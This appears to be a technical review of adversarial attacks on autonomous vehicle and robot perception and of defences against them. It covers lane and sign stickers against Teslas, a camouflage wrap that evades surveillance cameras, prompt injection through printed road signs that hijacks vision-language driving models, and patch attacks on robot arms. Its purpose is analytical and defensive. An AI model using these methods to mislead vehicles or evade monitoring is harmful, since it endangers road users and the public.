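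Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to erase a lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed even the smallest change that worked. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

Creating a lane was easier. The team put small stickers on the road, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane as if they continued its own. The same training might explain both results, because a network that learns to recognise a lane from a few worn fragments may also detect one from a few stickers.

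Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), several of them from the same lab, developed this into a systematic search in *Too Good to Be Safe*. Their program looks for markings that are as faint as possible to people but produce as clear a lane as possible in the car's output. In a road test, a false lane again led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. They left erasing real lanes to future work.

As with signs, the researchers found it easier to make the system detect something that wasn't there than to hide something real. The cause may be different, because sign memory works over the car's whole approach to a sign, while the lane network's weakness appeared in single images.

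Neither account gives a success rate over repeated drives, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Tesla replied in 2019 that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. That reply depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

The lab's third target was the automatic windscreen wipers, which rely on a camera and a neural network instead of a rain sensor. The network scores how likely the windscreen is to be wet, from 0 to 1. The team raised the score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a digital change to the image that people could hardly see. That pattern couldn't work as a physical object because it altered every pixel. The team therefore showed patterns on a screen, filmed them with the car's camera, and used the scores to improve them until the wipers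 came on. Fine speckled noise hardly raised the score, probably because the camera couldn't resolve it, but coarser textures worked. Tesla objected that drivers would not face a screen directly in front of the windscreen.

### The speed-limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes an attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with an older camera system from the supplier Mobileye. McAfee's researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread speed-limit signs, then tested the stickered signs against the cars. The attack transferred to the cars almost immediately, and a Model X displayed 85 mph for a 35 mph sign.

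They then removed stickers to find out how few the attack needed. It still worked with only one small piece of tape, which slightly altered the shape of a digit. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

This weakens the result as evidence for adversarial design. If plain tape was enough, the optimised stickers may have worked on the cars for the same simple reason, and the surrogate may have contributed little. The test is better evidence that a small change could cause an early commercial sign reader to make a serious mistake. That is arguably worse for safety, since a crude change takes no expertise and could happen by accident.

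The misread sign affected driving only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. The car then adopted the displayed limit and began to speed up, and the researchers braked well before it reached 85 mph. Sign memory would not have helped, because a car that misreads the sign from the start would store the wrong number.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and found no sign of the weakness, though it describes this testing as very limited. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016, according to Fortune (2020). Mobileye replied that self-driving technology would supplement cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A current map can show that an 85 mph reading is wrong on a 35 mph road, but it may lack temporary signs at roadworks.

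*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, gave false sign notifications when researchers projected a road sign from a drone. The projection was a fake copy of an ordinary sign, not an adversarial pattern. The result shows that this system would accept a sign with no physical object behind it.

### A wrapped car and a roadside camera

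In the most publicised test of 2026, the target was a roadside camera and the adversarial object was the car. At Def Con, a hacking conference held in Las Vegas in August, security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock. Flock's systems read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, model and colour. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026), the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one.

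*An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Swearingen had worked on the project for about a year and run 31 million computer tests. But the public demonstration was a single test, which can't give a success rate, and the company that presented the car had not released its video when Carscoops wrote about it. The demonstration also needs a comparison with the same car unwrapped, and with an equally garish wrap that nobody had optimised.

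Even with a reliable wrap, a person could still find the car in the footage because, as TechSpot points out, the camera keeps recording. Carscoops doesn't say whether the camera also failed to read the number plate, which most searches would use.

Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had fooled every model he tested, but that a pattern that fools one model often fails on others. He is now looking for a pattern that works on many models at once. This matches the results on commercial cars, where a pattern that worked every time on one car failed on the rest.

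### Newer vehicles and real incidents

Other physical tests from 2026 used much smaller vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compared five kinds of attack, including projected images and interference with the network connection, on two low-cost model cars. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a patch that steers a car towards a place the attacker chooses, and it also used a model car for its physical test. A study of roadside signs with written commands used a model car too. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink and Paper*, Ismail (2026) writes that these signs are not necessarily a danger to existing self-driving vehicles yet.

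None of these studies tested a driverless taxi, and results from privately owned cars are a poor guide to one. A taxi may carry LiDAR, radar and a detailed map, which should make a sign harder to hide, and Ismail notes that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign should still brake for crossing traffic. But a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to ignore a false sign or take over when the car follows a false lane.

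Researchers carried out all the demonstrations on commercial products, and none documents a malicious use of a printed pattern against a car on a public road. In 2019 Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the Keen Lab report. A year later, McAfee called its own work "highly academic".

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A car that fails to stop at a stop sign with stickers on it looks like a car with a faulty detector, and an investigator would need the camera images, the software version and the sign to tell the difference. Failed attempts would leave even less evidence, and the commercial tests suggest that most attempts to hide a sign would fail.

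People seem willing to pay for patterns that hide their own vehicles. Swearingen sought $5,000 on Kickstarter for his project and had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company Middle East reported on it. The first widespread use of physical adversarial patterns may therefore come from drivers who want to avoid surveillance cameras. The cameras' operators can update the software once they know what the pattern looks like.

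## Are models that interpret scenes or steer directly easier to fool?

Most attacks on vehicles have targeted a detector, whose output other software tracks and checks before the car acts. Some newer designs replace much of that chain with one large model that turns camera images into a decision or a path to follow. Readable text can fool some of these models because they may treat words in the scene as instructions, which ordinary detectors don't do. It is less clear whether they are also easier to fool with patterns, since none of the studies so far compares the two designs under the same conditions.

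### What replaces the detector and the planner

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and outputs text or decisions. An image encoder turns each image into features, and a connecting network converts them into the form the language model uses for words. The driving system DriveLM, for example, gives such a model six camera images, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and then asks what the car should do. Developers hope the model's general knowledge will help in rare situations, such as a roadworker holding up a handwritten sign.

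An *end-to-end driving model* takes images, speed and navigation data and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few moments. A simple controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. A *vision-language-action model* takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements, usually for a robot arm.

In a conventional pipeline, the tracker requires several detections before confirming an object, and the planner can apply fixed rules to a list of objects. A model that steers directly may have no such list, so those checks can't be applied. Developers can still keep a separate emergency brake, and some models use several frames at once. Without the list, an attacker also can't hide an object just by pushing one score below a threshold, and has to change a decision that depends on the whole scene.

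Some of these models describe the objects they find, but their decisions don't have to follow from the descriptions. In one test in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o identified an obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision, then recommended driving forward because of an instruction on a sign.

### Text that works as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same input, so it can mistake words in the material for instructions. Attacks that exploit this are called *prompt injection*. If the model accepts images, the words can be on a printed sign.

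In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions into images to make models switch from their assigned task to another. The attack succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-4V 15.8% of the time. It required a model good at both reading characters and following instructions, so improving those skills can make a model more vulnerable.

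Burbano and colleagues designed signs to mislead drones and cars. They used a language model to propose short phrases and refine them based on the target model's responses. A search program then tried combinations of phrases and colours on many images at once. The attacker could query the target model and knew its task and standing instructions, but could not access its parameters.

In the three tests, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to choose its next action, and a drone running CloudTrack had to find a police car. The targets were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a much smaller open model. The driving test used DriveLM's questions, but the models answering them were general-purpose, so the results don't show how easily a model trained for driving is fooled.

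The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on images that the researchers had not used in the design.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

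On the images used to design the attack, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 81.8% of driving trials and 72.8% of landing trials. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, presumably from another version of the paper. All these trials used digitally inserted signs.

InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer on a third of the images even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its stronger reading ability, which fits the findings of Kimura and colleagues.

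In a flight simulator, the model's answer also determined where the drone went. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

The physical test used printed signs and a small robot car, with another robot car blocking its way. The researchers took photographs with the car's camera and asked the models what to do. GPT-4o recommended driving on in 4.3% of photographs without a sign, and in 87.8% and 92.5% with the sign in two positions. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%.

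Printing and uneven lighting evidently don't stop this attack. But the rates are based on answers to photographs, not collisions, and a simple distance sensor could still have stopped the car. The comparison photographs contained no sign, so a sign with harmless text would have been a better control.

### Why text might transfer more easily than a pattern

A pattern designed on one model fools another only if it disturbs features that both models use, which depends on how well their gradients align. Text may transfer without shared features, because two models can recognise letters in different ways and still arrive at the same meaning. Developers also deliberately train these models to read and follow instructions. Letters are large, high-contrast shapes, so they should survive distance and blur better than most fine patterns.

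Some of the results in *CHAI* support this explanation. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English all changed the driving decision in the examples shown, although Chinese and Spanish writing share almost no shapes. Full access to a model's parameters did not significantly improve the attack, which suggests that it doesn't rely on details specific to one model.

Burbano and colleagues also separated the effect of the wording from that of the colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, optimised colours with a poor phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and the two together 72.8%. In the CloudTrack test, the corresponding rates were 0%, 86.5% and 92.0%. The wording mattered more in both tests, but optimising the colours nearly tripled the good phrase's success rate in the landing test, so the phrase's meaning alone doesn't explain the results.

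None of this directly shows transfer between models. The researchers ran the design process separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, and they use "transferability" to mean success on new images. A fair test would show one model a sign designed for the other.

They also tried an optimised pattern without readable text on the landing task. It succeeded only 10% of the time, or 40% when it covered 64% of the image. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model harder to mislead with a pattern. However, this test used a third model, LLaVA, so its results are not directly comparable with those for text. Patterns have also been much more effective in other studies.

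GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to signs, but they remain vulnerable to prompt injection in general. The Decoder reports that when attackers had ten attempts, prompt injection worked at least once against Anthropic's later Opus 4.5 in more than 30% of test cases.

### Patches that transfer between vision-language models

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, tested patches on 12 general-purpose models. They optimised the patterns only on three surrogate models, all versions of CLIP. They altered about 1% of each street photograph so that CLIP's features for it moved closer to those for a picture containing a stop sign. They used GPT-4o, itself one of the 12 targets, to choose where each patch went and to draw the stop-sign picture. They then asked each model which object would most influence the car's next decision.

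The models reported the nonexistent stop sign in 10.9% to 40.3% of 992 photographs, or 24.4% on average. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable. Two older patch methods never exceeded 8.8% on any model, but the best earlier transfer method averaged 20.9%, so most of *PhysPatch*'s success doesn't come from what is new in it.

These results are digital, and there is good reason to doubt that the patches would survive printing. To make the patch less noticeable, Guo and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. That is less than the average shift that Sharif and colleagues measured from printing and scanning alone. Guo and colleagues also designed each patch for one photograph, so the results show transfer across models but not across viewpoints. They tried the attack in 10 real scenes and show a successful example, but give no success rate.

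*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, with patches on roadside advertising panels in the CARLA simulator. The attack used a query-based search that favoured changes bringing the model's written answer closer to an unsafe recommendation, such as accelerating towards a crossing.

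The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames under attack, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. At the crossing, the share of frames in which Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92.3% to 21.2%. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. Because these shares total 116.6%, it must have mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended the unsafe action in at least 16.6% of frames. As with the GPT-4o sign, the model could perceive correctly and still make an unsafe decision.

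The unsafe recommendations lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that waiting for the same recommendation in 3 to 5 frames would not protect a car. However, their highway figures are hard to reconcile, because a car at 85 km/h covers about 80 m during 7.8 such frames, yet they report that the attacks failed beyond 30 m.

### Do different driving models share the same weakness?

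The same laboratory then tested whether a patch designed on one of the three models fooled the other two. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report "transfer rates" of 73% to 91% at the crossing. A transfer rate is the patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed on. For example, a patch designed on Dolphins succeeded in 76.0% of frames on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate was 58.3/76.0, or 77%. The table gives success rates rather than transfer rates.

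| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD. By the paper's formula, its transfer rate was 101%, but the paper lists 85%. Across this test and a similar highway test, transferred patches succeeded in 58% to 74% of frames, which is still high for attacks on a model that wasn't used to design them.

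The researchers attribute the transfer mainly to similar image encoders. This is reasonable, and *Safety in Embodied AI* also warns that a weakness in a widely shared encoder passes to every system built on it. The researchers group Dolphins and LeapVAD together because both use encoders based on CLIP, but patches transferred better between LeapVAD and OmniDrive than between LeapVAD and Dolphins, so these figures don't support the grouping.

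The two studies also don't show which design is safest. Patches succeeded on OmniDrive in 71.8% of frames in the comparison study and 84.4% in the transfer study, although both used the same simulated crossing. The transfer study had only five runs per condition.

Neither study reports results for an ordinary poster in the same place, so some of the effect may come from the presence of a large, bright panel. Both studies count the model's recommendations, not what a car with an emergency brake would have done. All the tests took place in simulation, and Fernandez and colleagues leave physical trials to future work.

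### A pattern that changes as the car drives

*Beyond Crash* describes JackZebra, an attack that displays patterns on a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim. Unlike a printed pattern, the display can be changed if the victim's car starts to recover from an error. The attacker prepares several patterns in advance, each meant to make the victim steer by a certain amount. During the drive, a rear-facing camera shows how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's chosen route, and software switches to the pattern that should bring it back.

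The attack targeted two driving models that output waypoints, SimLingo (a vision-language-action model) and TCP (a smaller end-to-end model). In CARLA, it brought each model to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes.

Individual patterns were much less reliable than that. After a switch, SimLingo's steering changed in the intended direction 73.3% of the time, and TCP's a little under 80%. Chance would give about 50%, since steering can change only to the left or right. The attack's overall reliability probably comes mostly from repeated corrections. A single printed patch can't be corrected this way, so these results provide little evidence about roadside prints.

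The paper also gives no success rate for a leading car with a blank screen, so part of the effect could come from the driving model following the vehicle in front.

The physical test used a small Donkey Car running TCP indoors, with a phone as the screen on the car ahead. The navigation command was always to go straight.

| Pattern shown | Average steering angle, first room | Average steering angle, second room |
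| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +1.4° | +0.3° |
| Left | −20.5° | not tested |
| Straight | −5.3° | +0.2° |
| Right | +13.1° | +10.0° |

These are substantial changes for a car that can steer up to 60° either way, and they followed the pattern on the screen. But each room had only one short sequence of patterns, and the car had no destination, so the only evidence for hijacking a whole route comes from simulation.

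The transfer test was also narrow. In tests on four routes, patterns designed on one version of TCP made two other versions follow 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. All the versions use the same type of image backbone. The paper doesn't report trying TCP patterns on SimLingo, which would have been a much harder test.

### Patches against robot arms

A vision-language-action model for a robot arm repeatedly chooses the arm's next movement, and each mistake changes what the camera records next. An arm that misses a cup by a few centimetres may knock it over, which makes the task harder even if the adversarial patch has no further effect.

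In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed patches on OpenVLA, a public model, and tested them on newer versions that other researchers had retrained with a different method. One version was trained on four groups of tasks together, and the others on one group each. The table shows the share of simulated attempts in which the robot completed its task, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. UADA is an earlier attack that tries to push the robot's action as far as possible from the correct one.

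| Patch | Joint version, surrogate trained in simulation | Joint version, surrogate trained on real data | Separate versions, surrogate trained in simulation | Separate versions, surrogate trained on real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| UADA | 41.3% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 84.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 5.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 61.5% |

Lu and colleagues use "physical" for tests in which the surrogate was trained on real recordings, but the robots attempting the tasks were simulated. The table also has no results for a plain or random patch, so it doesn't show how much any unfamiliar object in view would disrupt these models.

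The new patch aims mainly at the features that the image encoder and connecting network produce. The researchers found that a single linear map from the surrogate's features could account for about 65% of the variation in the target's. If such a map exists, and $\Delta z$ and $\Delta g$ are the changes that a patch causes in the surrogate's and target's features, then

$\|\Delta g\| \geq \sigma_{min}\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon$

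where $\sigma_{min}$ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part that the map doesn't explain. With $\sigma_{min} = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a change of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 3 in the target.

The guarantee disappears if the map sends even one direction to zero, because $\sigma_{min}$ is then zero. That could easily happen here, since Lu and colleagues themselves conclude that the models share only a limited set of directions. A patch can still transfer if it moves the features along those shared directions, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

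The experiments give better support for attacking features. In the hardest column of the table, removing the feature objective raised the robots' success from 61.5% to 85.8%. Removing the part that draws the model's attention to the patch, or the part that makes the patch's meaning conflict with the instruction, raised success by at most 2 percentage points.

All the models in the table descend from OpenVLA. The researchers also report some transfer to π0, which has a different backbone and training method, and describe this as the most challenging case. The evidence for transfer across camera positions is thinner. The researchers varied the patch's position, tilt and rotation while designing it and report transfer across viewpoints, but their main results don't separate success by camera position.

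*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers another reason why a patch can work on related models. It found that a UADA patch produces strong robot-like features where the patch is and weakens the features of the real robot, so the model may be wrong about where its own arm is. Lu and colleagues also noticed that UADA patterns resemble the robot's gripper, but they saw this as overfitting. The two views can both be right, because a false gripper could fool many models that control the same robot, even on new tasks, but should work less well on a robot that looks different.

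*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a particular action, and optimises each patch over varied scenes and tasks. In the black-box version, the attacker needs to see only the actions the robot chooses, but must be able to query the model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker sees only the beginning of a task and can't change the patch afterwards. Their patch disrupts the link between the instruction and the target object, and makes the arm's path curve more so that errors build up. They report that it significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

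## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A defender can train the detector on attacked images, remove suspicious regions from each image, use a masking procedure with a proof of robustness, or check the detector's output against other information. The hardest test is an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat it. Several defences that do well against ordinary patches fail against adaptive attacks.

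### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$

where $x$ is a training image, $y$ the correct answer, $L$ the model's loss and $\Delta$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. In practice the computer alternates between the two in small steps.

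The choice of $\Delta$ largely determines which attacks the model learns to resist. Most work on classifiers allowed a tiny change to every pixel, which no printed object can make. Patches are closer to the physical threat, but a detector's training images contain many objects, each with many possible patch positions. *IPG* (2025) therefore calls it impractical to generate a new patch at every training step. For example, adapting one earlier method to an image with five objects would take 250 network passes per update if it used 10 steps and tried 4 extra positions at each step.

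*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to one pass. It puts a square at a random position on an object, divides the square into 64 cells and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change does the most damage. It then adds faint noise of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels to the whole image. The patch changes each pixel by at most 64 levels, so it is milder than a real patch, which can take any colour.

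The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence, and all the attacks were digital. AdvPatch is the patch by Thys and colleagues, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing patterns.

| Defence | Photographs, no attack | AdvPatch | Rendered scenes, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
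| NAPGuard (patch removal) | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi (patch removal) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT's training images contained no adversarial clothing, yet it resisted both clothing patterns far better than the other defences. It lowered the detector's score on clean photographs by 0.8 points. These figures cover only people. Across all 80 kinds of object in COCO, small patches still reduced the PBCAT detector's average precision to 37.8, compared with 18.4 for an undefended detector.

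Surprisingly, training on patches alone gave no protection. That version scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector, and less than 2 against either clothing pattern. Adding the faint noise raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8, so the noise made the most difference even though it least resembles a physical attack. Larger training patches made the detector weaker, perhaps because they hide too much of the object for the model to learn from.

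PBCAT may not do as well against the next attack. It scored 60.2 against AdvTexture when training kept half the cells in each square, but 43.7 when training kept 30% and 19.0 when it kept 70%. If Li and colleagues used these scores to choose the setting, AdvTexture wasn't entirely unseen. A version built on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

The two clothing patterns also have handicaps, since AdvTexture has to repeat across the cloth and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimised clothing without either limit. In digital tests, it cut the score of a detector trained on faint noise to 6.0. This is apparently the same detector that scored 30.5 and 39.6 in the table. They didn't test PBCAT, whose score might fall too.

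The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos in which it detected people wearing adversarial clothes in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting only weaken an attack. They usually do weaken the adversarial pattern, but difficult light can also weaken the detector.

### Finding and removing the patch

NAPGuard is a second detector, trained to draw boxes around adversarial patches instead of people or cars. The system blanks out whatever NAPGuard finds and passes the image to the main detector. Other methods rely on properties that patches tend to share. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Jedi locates areas where pixel values are unusually varied.

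*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine patch defences on 11 detectors. Under attack, average precision for people was 30.7 without a defence. NutNet, which uses a generative model to locate patches, raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector slightly better, so measuring how accurately a defence finds patches is a poor substitute for measuring the final detections.

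These attacks were not designed with the defences in mind, and the results also depend on the scene and on how familiar the patches are. A detector protected by NAPGuard scored 52.2 and 50.2 against two patch designs. Retraining NAPGuard on a large new dataset that contained neither design raised the scores to 73.2 and 70.9. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard's own score for finding patches fell from 99.5 on INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, to between 42.9 and 58.2 on four other datasets. It often missed small patches or drew the box too small, and PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

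The benchmark's physical test used phone photographs of 30 printed patches, taken from up to 9 m away. Defences that had worked in digital tests generally worked in this one too, although PAD did worse because it sometimes removed the people from the images. All the defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

An attacker who knows the defence can add it to the design objective:

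minimise $\mathbb{E}\,[\,S(x,p) + \gamma\,G(x,p)\,]$

where $S$ is the main detector's score for the person, $G$ is the patch finder's score for the patch $p$ in image $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. If $G$ stays below the patch finder's threshold, the system removes nothing. Evading LGS takes a smoother pattern, which designers already want because it survives printing. Jedi is harder to evade, because a less varied patch also tends to be a weaker attack. That may be why it did best among the removal methods against AdvPatch, though it failed against clothing.

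PAD and DIFFender also held up fairly well in the benchmark's adaptive tests. The researchers attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's random steps, both of which make gradients hard to compute. This protection is limited, because an attacker may be able to approximate the gradients. Phan and colleagues, for example, trained a network to imitate a camera chip from which they could not get gradients.

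The most demanding physical test used a shirt and trousers with an adversarial pattern. Zhang and colleagues filmed two people turning in circles in these clothes, and counted the attack as successful in any frame where the detector drew no adequate box around the person. It succeeded in 96.1% of frames against an undefended Faster R-CNN, and in at least 64.8% against each of nine defended versions, including NAPGuard, Jedi and the detector trained on faint noise. Clothes with a random pattern hardly affected detection in the digital tests, so the adversarial pattern caused most of the effect.

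### A proof that covers every patch of a given size

A *certified defence* avoids this contest by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given image. The best-known one is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed to work with any image classifier. It relies on a set of blank masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. The procedure has two rounds:

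1. Apply each mask separately and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these two-mask images give the same label as the first mask did, return that label. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label.

Three masks are enough to cover a two-pixel-wide patch anywhere in a row of six pixels: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5 and C covers 4 to 6. In this example, the row comes from a stop sign, and the classifier still labels the clean row "stop" under every pair of masks. The attacker now puts a patch on pixels 2 and 3, which only mask A covers completely.

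| First mask | Alone | With A | With B | With C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| B | speed limit | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| C | speed limit | stop | speed limit | speed limit |

In the first round, two of the three masked images give "speed limit". The image masked with A gives "stop", as do all of A's two-mask images, so the procedure returns "stop". The attacker can influence only the entries that don't involve A, because A hides the patch and makes the image identical to the clean one with the same masks.

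The general proof is similar. The first-round predictions can't all be the same wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label. A first-round mask that gives a wrong label fails the second round, because adding one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the first-round mask that hides the patch gives a different label and passes the second round. The procedure therefore always returns the correct label, whatever the patch looks like.

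On a 6 by 6 grid with a 2 by 2 patch, the same spacing in both directions gives nine 3 by 3 masks. Checking 45 predictions (36 different pairs and 9 single masks) then covers all 25 patch positions and every possible patch pattern. Using fewer masks saves time, but each must be larger and hides more of the image. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks spaced $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide.

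### What the certificates cover, and what they cost

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and that pass this check. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a patch covering 2% of the image.

Road signs are harder to defend. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser with 36 masks against a patch covering 2.4% of a German sign. With an ordinary classifier, it certified only 4.8% of images. A mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. Training the classifier on signs with pairs of masks over them raised certified accuracy to 60.0%.

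Retraining the classifier and adding the defence lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%. The defended system therefore misclassified one clean sign in 16, which would be hard to accept in a car. It got 85.7% right under digital patches, but Saxena and colleagues had designed those patches against the classifier without its masks. An attacker who adapted to the masks could do more damage, though no patch within the limit can reduce accuracy on these images below 60.0%.

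The guarantee doesn't depend on printing, light or viewing angle, provided the patch fits under one mask in the camera's image. It doesn't cover larger patches, and it covers two separate stickers only if the defender adds more masks. A 2.4% patch is small compared with the stickers and posters in the early stop-sign tests.

The defence needs 36 classifications per image if the first-round results agree and up to 666 if they don't. At 20 frames per second, that is between 720 and 13,320 classifications a second for one sign. An attacker can force the slower case by making the first-round results disagree.

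Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Their theorems cover mask placement, but the voting rule looks less secure. In their main design, six masks hide the patch, and when the labels disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times. Suppose an attacker produces the same wrong label under six masks that leave the patch visible, but allows the correct label under one more. The correct label then appears seven times and the wrong one six, so the system returns the wrong one. This attack may be difficult in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out, so the 75.5% is not an established guarantee.

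Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a sign on the road may already carry an undetected patch. If the patch changes the label, a mask that hides it changes the label back, so the image fails the certification check. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but can't certify it.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this in *MRCert* by using up to four masks at once. On ImageNet, their method returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% of the images that a patch covering 0.5% of the area had changed. For a patch covering 2%, the figure was 24.8%. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

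### Why detection is harder to certify

Comparing outputs under different masks is harder for a detector than for a classifier, which returns only one label per image. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, and a mask can legitimately remove some of them. For example, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a patch 1 m wide on a lorry 10 m away spans 120 pixels, while a pedestrian 30 m away is about 20 pixels wide and 68 tall. A mask large enough for the patch can hide the pedestrian completely, so disagreement between masked images is normal in such scenes even without an attack.

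One remedy is to accept any object that the detector finds in at least one masked copy of the image. This makes real objects harder to hide but false ones easier to create, as does accepting a detection from either of two sensors.

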